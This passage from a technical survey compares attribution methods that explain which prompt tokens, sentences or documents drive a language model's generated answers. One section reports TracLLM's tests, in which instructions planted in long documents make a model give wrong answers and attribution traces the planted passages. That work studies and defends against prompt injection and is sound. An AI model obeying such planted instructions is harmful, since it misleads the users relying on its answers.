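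An attribution with a large completeness error can still rank tokens usefully. Nguyen removed or added tokens in order of their scores and compared the effect on the target score with that of random orders. The attribution did better than random on 91% of the generated tokens in the deletion test and on 78% in the insertion test. Completeness error correlated only weakly with these results (−0.26 and −0.22). However, beating random orders is a low standard. If the tests include the beginning-of-text token, a method could do well partly by ranking that token first, since removing it may disrupt the model whatever the question.

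Nguyen also points out that the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues covers only complete methods, so it does not apply to Integrated Gradients on this model. Users still cannot assume that the scores are informative.

### Turning a text answer into a number

Many companies let users see a model's answers but not its probabilities. According to Mindful Modeler, GPT-5 and Claude provide no log-probabilities, and some other models provide them only for the most likely tokens. Without the probabilities it needs, a perturbation method requires another way to turn a text answer into a target score.

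Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, compare six ways of doing this as part of a method called MExGen. The first needs probabilities. It removes part of the context, feeds the original answer back to the model and averages the log-probabilities of its tokens. The other five let the model write a new answer from the shortened context and measure how similar it is to the original:

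- Sim compares the embeddings of the two answers.
- BERT uses BERTScore, which matches the tokens of the two answers by their embeddings.
- BART uses the probability that a second language model gives to the original answer after reading the new one.
- SUMM does the same with a summarisation model.
- Log NLI uses a classifier's estimate of whether the original answer implies the new one.

They then computed the Spearman correlation between the attributions that result from each target score. The table shows how well the five text-only scores agree with the log-probability:

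| Text-only score | Summaries by DistilBART | Answers by Flan-T5-Large |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Sim | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Log NLI | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| SUMM | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| BART | 0.43 | 0.46 |

The text-only scores agree much better with one another, at 0.68 to 0.95 on the summaries and 0.77 to 0.89 on the answers. The ranking therefore depends more on whether the target score is based on text or on probabilities than on how the user compares two texts.

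This makes sense because text-only scores and log-probability scores measure different things. Suppose removing a sentence lowers the probability of a one-word answer from 0.9 to 0.6. If the model always picks the most likely word, the answer stays the same, so a text-only score shows no effect even though the log-probability falls. Text-only scores can also change a lot when a small change in probability leads the model to produce a differently worded answer.

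Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend using the log-probability where it is available, because its attributions did well even when tested with a different score. Otherwise they suggest BERT, which came closest to it. But in a survey of 88 machine learning practitioners, 57% thought attributions based on BERT explained a summary better, while only 35% preferred those based on the log-probability. The participants judged the highlighted text without seeing how the model responds to removals, so the survey measures how convincing the attributions look. DistilBART and Flan-T5-Large are fairly small models that read the input with an encoder, so the correlations could differ on current decoder-only models.

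Someone who sees only text can also ask the model which parts of the context mattered. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested this by removing the top-ranked text and measuring how much the output changed, where a larger change indicates a better ranking. On one set of news summaries, DeepSeek-V3's own rankings scored 10.5, compared with 12.7 for a LIME variant. On another set, the scores were closer, at 13.5 and 14.1. When log-probabilities were available, the smaller Granite-3.3 scored 9.5, far below the LIME variant's 18.9.

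### Shapley values when answers vary

Most chatbots pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can give different answers. A target score based on the log-probability of one fixed answer stays the same between runs, apart from small numerical differences. But if each run generates a new answer, v(S) in the Shapley formula becomes random.

Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) work out in *llmSHAP* which guarantees still hold. They consider completeness, symmetry (features that contribute equally to every set get equal scores) and the null-player property (a feature that never changes the value gets a score of zero).

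| Method | Completeness | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, new answer for every use of a set | no | yes | yes |
| Shapley value, one stored answer per set | yes | yes | yes |
| Shapley value within a sliding window of features | no | no | yes |
| Leave-one-out | no | yes | yes |

Completeness fails because the proof relies on values cancelling out. With two features, the scores are

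φ₁ = ½ (v(1) − v(∅)) + ½ (v(1,2) − v(2))

φ₂ = ½ (v(2) − v(∅)) + ½ (v(1,2) − v(1))

When we add the two lines, v(1) and v(2) cancel, leaving v(1,2) − v(∅). But if the model writes a new answer each time, v(1) might be 0.6 in the first line and 0.4 in the second, making the total off by 0.1. Storing the answer for each set of features and reusing it fixes this and cuts the number of runs for 10 features from about 10,000 to 1,024.

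The other two guarantees are weaker than the table suggests. They apply only if the measured values are exactly equal, which is rare when answers are random. Suppose a symptom in a medical prompt has no influence on the diagnosis. The answers with and without it will still differ a little by chance, so it gets a nonzero score. Storing answers makes the scores add up for one sample of random answers, but the symptom still gets a nonzero score, and a new sample would give different scores. Naudot and colleagues warn that stored answers can make the model look less random than it is. Averaging several answers for each set reduces the noise, but completeness then holds only approximately unless the averages are stored and reused.

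### Methods built for generation

Several newer methods address problems specific to generated text. They often appear in comparisons as competitors, but many of them explain different things.

ReAGent is a perturbation method that aims to find the tokens that the prediction of a single generated token depends on. It replaces tokens with plausible alternatives from another language model, which avoids the unnatural gaps that deletion leaves. It then records the change in the prediction and updates the tokens' importance scores over many rounds. Zhao and Shan (2024) compared ReAGent with seven common methods on six decoders and found it consistently more faithful.

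Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, take the idea of plausible replacements to its limit. For each prompt token, they ask how much more likely the answer is with that token than with the average token that could have stood in its place. The score of token i is

log [ p(answer | prompt) / Σ p(w | rest of prompt) · p(answer | prompt with w at position i) ]

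where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. The weights come from the model's own probabilities, by Bayes' rule. This is leave-one-out with the conditional treatment of absent features. It needs no baseline, but it takes a run of the model for every token in the vocabulary.

The score can be negative, which means typical replacements would make the answer more likely. In one prompt that began with "Passage", the fragment "age" had a negative score on a small Llama model. The model gave more weight to "entence", which would have turned the word into something like "Sentence". When Shilpika and colleagues changed "Passage" to "Sentence", the model gave a more coherent answer.

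*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* combines three quantities into one score for each token:

Mᵢ · (β Sᵢ + γ Iᵢ)

Mᵢ estimates how much of token i reaches the prediction through the attention layers. Sᵢ measures second derivatives, which can be large where the gradient is zero. Iᵢ is the change in the whole next-token distribution when the token is masked, and β and γ are weights the user sets. Because the formula multiplies by Mᵢ, a token with almost no attention flow gets almost no credit, even if masking it changes the prediction. The score is never negative, so it can't show whether a token made the answer more or less likely. When HETA disagrees with another method, it is hard to tell which of the three quantities is responsible.

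HETA's main test uses 2,000 texts that join an irrelevant story to a science passage containing the answer. The score is the share of attribution on the annotated science tokens minus the share on the story. Since the shares add up to 1 and HETA's attribution scores are never negative, its result cannot exceed 1. Yet the paper reports 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA, so the published numbers must have been calculated differently. This makes HETA's lead over other methods hard to interpret.

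CAGE deals with the problem of the second "Smith", where the prompt acts through text that the model has already written. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, first run an ordinary attribution method on every generated token, with both the prompt and the generated prefix eligible for credit. They set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest so that each generated token's scores sum to 1. Credit that went to an earlier generated token then passes back to whatever produced that token, until all of it reaches the prompt. If A is the table of rescaled scores, the total influence along all paths is

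A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

Suppose a model writes an intermediate result and then a final answer. The intermediate result gets 0.9 of its credit from the first prompt sentence and 0.1 from the second. The final answer gets 0.1 from the first sentence, 0.3 from the second and 0.6 from the intermediate result. If only direct credit counts, the second sentence ranks above the first. CAGE also counts the credit that passes through the intermediate result, so the first sentence gets 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 and the second gets 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36, which reverses the order.

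CAGE's calculation assumes that credit passes on in fixed proportions, but the final answer might depend on a part of the intermediate result that the first sentence didn't determine. For instance, the first sentence may have supplied a number and the second sentence its unit. If the answer uses only the unit, CAGE would still give most of the credit to the first sentence. Setting negative scores to zero also hides any sentence that made the answer less likely.

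Jacobian Scopes, from Liu and colleagues, vary the target score while leaving the attribution method the same. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's final hidden state with respect to a token's embedding. The token's score is ‖vᵀJ‖, where the vector v determines what the score explains:

| Variant | Choice of v | What it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | the output weights of one token | that token's logit |
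| Fisher | the direction that changes the predictions most | the whole next-token distribution |
| Temperature | the direction of the hidden state itself | how confident the model is |

The Semantic variant is the length of the logit's gradient. The Fisher variant is useful when many next words would be acceptable, as in a translation of a difficult line from Dante, because choosing one word to explain would be arbitrary. Each variant needs only one backward pass.

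Liu and colleagues replaced the highest-scored tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. On LLaMA-3.2 1B and the LAMBADA passages, the three variants scored −1.30, −1.32 and −1.32, where lower is better. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, the scores differed more, at −1.68, −1.77 and −1.86. The Fisher and Temperature variants did at least as well as the Semantic one in most settings, even though the test measures the probability of one specific token and neither variant uses that token. The most influential tokens may therefore be similar for all three target scores, even if the rest of the ranking changes. However, these scores are averages, and different sets of tokens can produce the same average.

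### How well different methods agree on decoders

In their main results, Walker and Ewetz, Liu and colleagues, and Shilpika and colleagues compare methods by their test scores and do not report correlations between the methods' rankings. Nguyen's correlations compare Integrated Gradients with itself, and those of Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare different target scores under the same algorithm. None of these studies directly measures how often two methods would pick different tokens for the same generated answer.

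Naudot and colleagues asked gpt-4.1-mini to diagnose patients from lists of symptoms and compared leave-one-out and the sliding-window method with full Shapley values. Leave-one-out's similarity to the Shapley values fluctuated with the number of symptoms, while the sliding window's similarity was steadier. But they report the results only as plots of cosine similarity, which can be high for very different rankings when all scores are positive. For example, the scores (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.71 although their order is reversed.

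Walker and Ewetz provide indirect evidence. They inserted irrelevant sentences into maths problems and checked what share of the relevant sentences received roughly equal parts of the attribution. The table gives the results without CAGE's tracing of credit:

| Method | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Attention × Integrated Gradients | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
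| Sentence replacement, change in whole distribution | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| ReAGent | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Sentence replacement, fall in log-probability | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

Integrated Gradients did best on the smaller Llama model and second worst on the larger one, while the perturbation methods barely changed. So the methods must give quite different scores on at least one of these models. It is unclear how much their rankings differ, because the measure also depends on how evenly a method spreads its scores.

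The two sentence-replacement methods make the same replacements and differ only in the target score, yet one gets 0.41 and the other 0.24 on the smaller Llama model. The gap is about as large as that between the better of the two and Integrated Gradients. This suggests that the choice of target score matters for perturbation methods as well as for the integration path in Nguyen's experiments.

The most reliable figure still comes from Arras and colleagues' test on verbs, in which AttnLRP and the plain gradient picked different top tokens in at least 61% of sentences. Both methods explained the same target score, so a mismatch in target scores cannot be the cause. But the test concerns a single predicted verb, with no generated prefix to receive part of the attribution.

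## Attribution over long contexts

When a chatbot answers from web pages, contracts or meeting transcripts, its prompt may contain tens of thousands of tokens. *Context attribution* scores parts of the prompt by their effect on the answer. The features are usually sentences, passages or whole documents, and the target score is usually the answer's probability or log probability.

A longer context does not necessarily make methods disagree. Suppose someone adds 10,000 words of filler to a prompt, and removing any part of it never changes the target score. The filler then gets a score of zero, and the exact leave-one-out scores and Shapley values of the original passages stay the same. But real long documents often state a fact more than once. They also contain too many features to test one by one, so people rely on small random samples or switch from tokens to larger features.

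### Repeated facts

Suppose that a prompt has six passages. Five of them state the same fact, and the target score rises by 1 if at least one of the five is present. The sixth passage is about something else and adds 0.1. With zᵢ equal to 1 if passage i is present and 0 if it is not, the target score is

f = 1 − (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)(1 − z₄)(1 − z₅) + 0.1z₆

Leave-one-out gives each copy of the fact a score of 0, because four copies remain after any one is removed. Another method fits a linear model to random subsets in which each passage has a 50% chance of being present. The weight of a copy is the average change in the target score from adding it. Adding a copy changes the score only if the other four are absent, which happens in 1 of 16 subsets, so the weight is 0.0625. In the Shapley calculation, a copy changes the score only if it comes before the other four. This happens in a fifth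 of all orders, so each copy gets 0.2.

All three methods give the unrelated passage 0.1, so only the Shapley value ranks the copies first. The result depends on the number of copies:

| Copies of the fact | Leave-one-out | Linear model | Shapley value | Unrelated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
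| 10 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The linear model and the Shapley value agree when there are two copies, as they did for "superb" and "excellent" in the three-word example, but differ when there are three or more. Repetition also lowers each copy's Shapley value, because the same total is divided among more copies. With eleven copies, the Shapley value also ranks the unrelated passage first. Adding up the scores of all the copies solves this for the Shapley value, since the sum is always 1. With five copies, the sum is only 0.31 for the linear model and 0 for leave-one-out.

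*Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) tests this difference on real text. It uses leave-one-out and Shapley values to choose which sentences to keep in a prompt, with the same learned value function and embeddings for both. Leave-one-out scored duplicated supporting sentences as if they contributed nothing, and its selection became close to random.

The same weakness can lead a system to reject correct answers. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) describes EVICT, a system that hides the region of a document image that a model cites and reruns the question. If the answer stays the same, EVICT treats it as not depending on the cited evidence and withholds it. But on chart questions, most of the answers that did not change were correct.

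The model's own memory can act as a further copy, and no one can delete it from the prompt. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a value, such as a year, with a false one in all the retrieved passages and asked the question again. If the model repeated the original value, they concluded that the answer came from memory. This was true of 35 of the 426 claims that they could classify for Qwen2.5-7B. They then checked whether attribution scores on the unedited passages could identify those claims. Leave-one-out reached an AUROC of 0.541 and the sampling method ContextCite 0.507. (AUROC is the chance that a score puts a random claim from memory on the correct side of a random claim from the passages, so guessing gives 0.5.)

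Both methods measure how much a passage raises the probability of the answer. The increase can be small if the model would have given the answer anyway, or if another passage also contains it. A low score for every passage is therefore not good evidence that the model ignored the context.

### ContextCite and the number of samples

For 98 sentences, leave-one-out needs 99 runs of the model. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use only 32 in an example about the weather in Antarctica. Their method works as follows:

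1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Choose a random subset of the sentences, with every subset equally likely, and delete the rest.
3. Compute the probability p that the model gives its original answer after reading the shortened context, and convert it to log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the chosen number of samples.
5. Fit a linear model to the results with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to exactly zero. The weights are the attribution.

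If g(v) is the converted probability for a subset v, and vᵢ is 1 when sentence i is present, Lasso minimises

Σ (g(v) − b − Σ wᵢvᵢ)² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

The second term is needed because ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 measurements. Infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and the penalty favours those in which only a few sentences have nonzero weights.

This works well if only a few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested that condition by counting the sentences whose removal changed a statement's probability by at least a factor of two. They found only a few, even in contexts with many sentences. But this test removes one sentence at a time, so it misses any fact that the context repeats.

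Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, show how much the number of samples can matter. They gave models about 5,000 tokens of randomly generated keys and values and asked for the value that belongs to one key. Only one pair is relevant, so the correct attribution is known. The table shows how often each method found it in 500 examples:

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
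| ContextCite, 8 samples | 82.8% | 80.8% |
| ContextCite, 64 samples | 100% | 100% |
| Similarity of hidden states | 91.0% | 73.4% |
| TokenShapley | 100% | 100% |

A calculation suggests why eight samples are too few. ContextCite identifies the relevant pair because the answer is likely when that pair is present and unlikely when it is absent. With eight samples, each pair has one of only 256 possible patterns of presence and absence. In a context of 75 pairs, there is a 25% chance that at least one other pair has the same pattern as the relevant one, and no regression can distinguish them. With 64 samples, such a match is practically impossible.

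More samples don't always help this much. Xiao and colleagues also tested ContextCite on questions about Wikipedia pages, scoring it against the passages that annotators had marked as the answer. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.329 with 8 samples to 0.405 with 64, but only to 0.412 with 256. Some of the remaining error may come from the annotations, since a model can rely on a different passage from the one an annotator marked.

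TokenShapley's perfect score on the key-value test also needs a caveat, because the method computes exact Shapley values for a separate predictor, not for the language model. This predictor finds the place in the context where the preceding words most resemble the text before the answer token, and predicts the token that comes next there. A passage can therefore get credit because it continues the same way as the answer, whether or not the language model used it.

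Repeated facts need many more samples than single ones. In the five-copy example, only 1 random subset in 32 lacks all five copies. With 32 samples, there is a 36% chance that no such subset comes up, and with 64 samples the chance is still 13%. If none does, the fact is present in every sample, so the measurements contain no information about its effect and a sparse regression gives every copy a score of 0. ContextCite's scores for repeated facts can therefore change considerably between runs with different random subsets.

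A method that also estimates interactions could in principle detect that the copies are redundant. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) write in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that earlier work guarantees a method can recover interactions if they are few and randomly located. Repeated facts fit neither condition well. Five copies of a fact produce 31 nonzero terms for their separate and joint effects, one for every combination of copies, and ten copies produce 1,023. These terms are not randomly located, because they all involve the same few passages.

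### Faster leave-one-out

*AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up leave-one-out itself by reusing stored computations, scoring large sections before the sentences inside them, and replacing the model with a smaller one for some or all of the work. These shortcuts sacrifice some accuracy. The smaller the substitute model, the less its attributions resemble those of the original.

*AttriBoT* also describes ContextCite as an approximation of leave-one-out. This is accurate if the sentences contribute independently, but not if they repeat each other. In the five-copy example, a linear model fitted to all possible subsets gives each copy 0.0625, where leave-one-out gives 0, and more samples would not remove the difference.

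Liaw and colleagues prove that the cost of leave-one-out need not grow with the length of the prompt. Their algorithm estimates the effect of removing each token from derivatives in random directions. It then identifies the tokens with the least certain estimates and removes those one at a time. To get every estimate within an error proportional to ε, it needs on the order of

√(log(1/ε)) / ε

runs, however many tokens there are. For ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 215, to be multiplied by an unknown constant. They also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can do better by more than a constant factor.

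The guarantee assumes that the model is *stable*, meaning that the higher-order terms in its Taylor expansion shrink quickly. Whether this holds depends partly on how the software gradually removes a token. Liaw and colleagues gradually mask the attention the token receives, and they report results consistent with stability on Llama-3.2-1B. Each run also takes more computation than an ordinary one, because it computes derivatives as well as the output.

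Because the error limit is absolute, the algorithm can't rank the tokens if removing each one alone changes the target score by less than ε, as may well happen in a long prompt. Even perfect leave-one-out scores would be 0 for the copies of a repeated fact.

### TracLLM and planted instructions

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, avoid scoring every passage separately. Their method searches for the K passages that contributed most, in these steps:

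1. Split the context in half repeatedly until there are more than K groups of passages.
2. Score each group with an existing method, such as the Shapley value, treating the group as one feature.
3. Keep the K groups with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Split each remaining group in half and score the new groups.
5. Continue until every remaining group is a single passage.

With 200 passages and K = 5, the search starts with 8 groups of 25 and then scores up to 10 smaller groups in each of about five further rounds. Each random order in the Shapley calculation therefore requires scoring at most 58 groups instead of 200 passages. MExGen also starts with large units and divides only the important ones. A relevant passage can be discarded early if its group gets a low score.

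TracLLM also averages only the largest 20% of a group's contributions across the sampled orders, rather than all of them. In the five-copy example, each copy comes first in a fifth of the orders, so its score rises from 0.2 to 1. Two passages that are useful only in combination also get high scores, since each one completes the pair in half of the orders. However, the scores no longer satisfy completeness, because those of the five copies add up to 5 although together the copies raise the target score by only 1. Finally, TracLLM runs the search with several attribution methods and gives each passage the highest score that any of them assigns.

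To compare methods, Wang and colleagues planted an instruction at five random places in each document, telling Llama-3.1-8B to give a certain wrong answer. The documents came from MuSiQue (Wikipedia paragraphs), NarrativeQA (stories) and QMSum (meeting transcripts), with average lengths of about 10,600 to 18,400 words. They split each document into 100-word passages and took the five that each method ranked as most responsible for the wrong answer. The table shows the share of those passages that contained part of a planted instruction.

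| Method | MuSiQue | NarrativeQA | QMSum | Seconds per answer, MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 9 |
| Asking the model to cite | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 192 |
| Shapley value, 5 random orders | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 456 |
| Shapley value, 20 random orders | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1,876 |
| ContextCite, 500 samples | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 411 |
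| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 404 |
| Each passage on its own | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 4 |

These results imply that leave-one-out and the Shapley value with 20 orders shared at most 22% of their top five passages on average on MuSiQue, since at most 17% of leave-one-out's top passages contained planted text and only 5% of the Shapley value's lacked it. Both methods explain the probability of the same answer, score the same passages and delete the passages treated as absent, so a mismatch in settings can't account for the difference. Most of it must come from how they divide credit for a repeated instruction.

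The gap between 5 and 20 random orders, in contrast, is a sampling error, and its size is close to what the five-copy example implies. In each order, only the copy that comes first gets any credit. On average, 67% of the copies come first at least once in 5 orders, and 99% do in 20 orders. Wang and colleagues measured 0.68 and 0.95 on MuSiQue. The example is much simpler than a real document, but it suggests that 5 orders did badly mainly because some copies never came first.

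The gradient does about as well as random guessing, which would find planted text about 5% of the time on MuSiQue. Wang and colleagues suspect that gradients become noisy in long contexts. The researchers sum the absolute gradients of the tokens in a passage, so noise accumulates instead of cancelling out. Saturation is another possible reason, since each copy in the five-copy formula has a gradient of zero, as well as a leave-one-out score of zero.

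The accurate method in the table that needs the least computation scores each passage by the probability of the answer when the model reads only that passage. It works here because each planted instruction is enough on its own to produce the answer. In another test, one planted text gave Bob's favourite phrase and another contained an instruction to output that phrase. With GPT-4o-mini, the single-passage method found only 14% of the planted texts, compared with 95% for TracLLM. So the five-copy test mainly measures how well methods handle repetition, and the best method on it can fail when an answer depends on several passages together.

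Deleting the passages that TracLLM found also reduced the attack's success rate from 77% to 3% when three instructions were planted in the MuSiQue documents. TracLLM's speed advantage grows with context length. At 40,000 words, Shapley values with 20 orders took 18 times as long, though this estimate comes from a single document.

### Documents as features

With whole documents as features, exact Shapley values become practical to compute again, since six documents have only 64 subsets. But scoring whole documents, like scoring grouped words, can hide important details. If one sentence in a document raises the target score by 0.5 and another lowers it by 0.5, the document can get a score of 0 even though the model relied on both sentences.

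Chance overlap is also higher with fewer features, so a higher top-k overlap for documents than for sentences does not by itself show that the methods agree better.

Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, attribute each answer token to the documents that a search component retrieved. For large sets of documents they use KernelSHAP, but leave out a step that assumes independent features, because retrieved documents often overlap in content. They run the model on a limited number of document subsets, then stabilise the estimates by fitting KernelSHAP many times to different portions of the results and averaging the fits, which requires no further runs of the model.

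With five documents, the averaged scores were closer to the exact Shapley values than those from ordinary KernelSHAP. Fitting KernelSHAP once to pairs of complementary subsets gave the most consistent scores across repetitions, but not the most accurate ones, so a more stable ranking can be further from the exact one.

Randl and colleagues also found that the scores were almost binary, with a few documents scoring high and the rest clustering near a low value. The order of the low-scoring documents is mostly noise, as it is for unimportant words in a sentence. Top-k overlap is therefore more informative here than Spearman's correlation, with k set to the number of documents that clearly stand out. The documents averaged only about 50 to 90 words, so it is uncertain whether the pattern holds for long ones.

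*MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) presents an attribution method meant for paying publishers whose pages contribute to an AI-generated answer. A language model divides the answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point. For any set of sources, the value of a point is the highest rating among them, which makes exact Shapley values easy to compute. If one source supports a point with a rating of 0.4 and another with a rating of 1, they share the first 0.4 equally and the stronger source gets the remaining 0.6, so their scores are 0.2 and 0.8. Five equally good sources would get 0.2 each, as in the five-copy example.

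Patel and colleagues compared MaxShapley with full Shapley values on about 100 questions from each of three datasets, with six sources per question. Kendall's tau between the two methods was above 0.5 on the multi-step questions in HotPotQA and MuSiQue, and lower on the search queries in MS MARCO. MaxShapley used less than 6% of the tokens needed for the full calculation. KernelSHAP needed 4 to 9 times as many tokens as MaxShapley to reach a similar correlation.

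If there are no ties, a tau of 0.5 means the two methods order a quarter of the source pairs differently. Part of this disagreement may come from the target score. For the full Shapley values, the system generates a new answer from every subset of sources, and a language model grades it. These grades can be unreliable. In one case, two answers with the same meaning got average grades of 0.3 and 1.0.

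MaxShapley also differs from ContextCite and leave-one-out in that it measures whether a source supports the answer, not whether the source caused the model to give it. It never removes a source to see how the answer changes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call these two kinds of measurement *corroborative* and *contributive* attribution. If a model misreads a sentence and gives a false answer, contributive attribution should point to that sentence, but corroborative attribution may identify no source, because none supports the answer. The two can therefore rank sources differently without either being wrong.

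### Disagreement on news summaries

In *Explainable News Summarization*, Aswani and Shetty (2024) directly measured agreement between methods on longer generated text. They compared LIME, Grad-SHAP, DeepLIFT and attention weights on 500 news articles from each of two datasets, summing the token scores within each sentence and then ranking the sentences. They used BART for XSum and PEGASUS for CNN/DailyMail, both of which process the article with an encoder. The software truncated articles to 1,024 tokens.

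| | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| Average article length | 431 words | 760 words |
| Average summary length | 23 words | 56 words |
| Highest Spearman correlation | 0.64 (attention and DeepLIFT) | 0.44 (attention and Grad-SHAP) |
| Lowest Spearman correlation | 0.10 (attention and LIME) | 0.17 (LIME and Grad-SHAP) |
| Top-11 overlap, attention and DeepLIFT | 0.75 | 0.60 |

LIME agreed least with the other methods on both datasets, perhaps partly because it is the only one of the four that removes parts of the text.

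Aswani and Shetty conclude that attribution methods agreed less on CNN/DailyMail than on XSum because its articles and summaries are longer and more complex. The evidence for an effect of length is weak because the model and the type of summary also differed between the two datasets. Some pairs of methods also agreed slightly better on the longer articles, such as LIME and Grad-SHAP, whose correlation was 0.15 on XSum and 0.17 on CNN/DailyMail.

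The drop in top-11 overlap may be mostly because random rankings overlap less on longer articles. If sentences average about 22 words, the typical XSum article has 20 sentences and the typical CNN/DailyMail article has 35, so random rankings would overlap by 0.55 and 0.31. After correcting for this, the observed overlaps of 0.75 and 0.60 become 0.44 and 0.42, which are nearly equal. The correlation between attention and DeepLIFT also fell, from 0.64 to 0.38, which chance overlap can't explain.

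Aswani and Shetty then tested whether splitting an article into segments would raise agreement between attribution methods. They grouped its sentences by meaning, had the model summarise each group separately and applied the attribution methods to those summaries. On CNN/DailyMail, the top-4 overlap between attention and Grad-SHAP rose from 0.33 to 0.67. They take such increases as support for their approach.

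But a segment contains fewer sentences than a whole article, so random rankings overlap more. In a segment of seven sentences, for example, the expected top-4 overlap is 0.57, compared with 0.11 in an article of 35. At those lengths, correcting for chance would turn the rise from 0.33 to 0.67 into a slight fall, from 0.25 to 0.23. The rank correlations did not improve either. On XSum, the correlation between attention and DeepLIFT fell from 0.64 to 0.43.

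Each segment got its own summary, so the methods were explaining different outputs before and after the split. Even a clear improvement in agreement would therefore not have shown that shorter inputs make methods agree. Grouping sentences by meaning also tends to put restatements of the same fact into one segment, which keeps the redundancy that makes methods disagree.

### Does agreement fall as the context grows?

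A direct test would keep the question, the answer and the model fixed, add text to the context in several steps, and measure how closely the methods agree at each length. Irrelevant text and repeated facts would need separate conditions because, judging by the five-copy example, they should give very different results. No published study appears to have run such a test.

The closest experiment varied the context length but used only one attribution method at a time. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* scored how much each word helped a language model's activations predict recorded brain activity. It ranked the same 80 words twice, once as the whole context and once as the end of a 640-word context. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of about 0.44, and the sets of top words barely overlapped. The top words were more stable when the target was the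 model's next-word prediction, which depended mostly on a narrow set of recent words. How much a longer context changes the ranking therefore depends on what the attribution explains.

Splitting a long input to save time raises a similar problem. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* reports that scoring inputs of 2,048 tokens in overlapping windows cut the running time from 1,230 to 690 seconds per 1,000 examples, while the score on a perturbation test fell slightly, from 0.58 to 0.54. But if a fact occurs once in each of five windows and the method scores each window separately, leave-one-out would give each copy 1 instead of 0, because each is the only copy in its window. Two people using the same method on the same document could therefore rank its passages differently if only one of them split it into windows.

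## Whether tests or consensus can settle a disagreement

In an example from *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* by Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, the plain gradient gave "eastwood" the highest score of all the tokens in a BERT classifier's input, a film review sentence, while Gradient×Input and LIME gave it the lowest. A developer who suspects that the classifier relies on names could not tell from these attributions whether it does. The developer could check whether other methods score "eastwood" high or low, or test the attributions against the model's behaviour.

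### What agreement and disagreement prove

Jain and Wallace expected faithful methods to correlate, so when attention weights correlated only weakly with gradients and leave-one-out scores, they took this as evidence against attention. They did not treat either gradients or leave-one-out scores as ground truth. The two also measure different things, because Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when computing gradients, while removing a word lets the weights change. Neely and colleagues describe how other researchers then began to cite higher agreement as evidence that a new method was better.

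Jukić and colleagues make the argument explicit. A trained model, they write, "can only have a single feature importance ranking for its decision", so if two methods disagree, at least one is unfaithful. If there really is a single correct ranking t, this conclusion is strong. Any pair of tokens that rankings a and b put in different orders must be wrong in one of them, so without ties

τ(a, t) + τ(b, t) ≤ 1 + τ(a, b)

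The tau between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on DistilBERT is 0.05, so their correlations with the correct ranking could average at most about 0.52, and at least one method would be far off.

But the premise fails in the three-word examples, where leave-one-out and the Shapley value are both exact and still rank different words first. The argument works only when two methods estimate the same quantity, as Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP do when they share a baseline. Their tau of 0.50 on DistilBERT therefore means at least one of them was inaccurate.

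Neely and colleagues argue that a ranking of words by importance captures only a small part of a model's behaviour, so several rankings may be equally faithful. For example, if two words together reveal a contradiction between sentences, it is unclear which should rank higher. They take the low agreement in their experiments as evidence against using agreement as a test. However, inaccurate methods would also produce low agreement. Their argument shows that conflicting rankings can all be faithful, but it does not show that the rankings they measured are.

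Agreement between methods is even weaker evidence than disagreement. Two methods can agree because they do nearly the same computation, as DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP did on one BiLSTM, or because they fail in the same case, as the gradient and leave-one-out do when a prompt repeats a fact. Jukić and colleagues acknowledge that using agreement as a test assumes that most methods are close to the truth, which they cannot verify. Agreement is more useful when the methods divide interactions differently, since it suggests that the ranking does not depend much on how interactions are divided. A method that disagrees with the rest may deserve some suspicion, because the method that diverged most in Kamp and colleagues' experiments was usually the most biased towards certain positions.

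### Averaging the attributions

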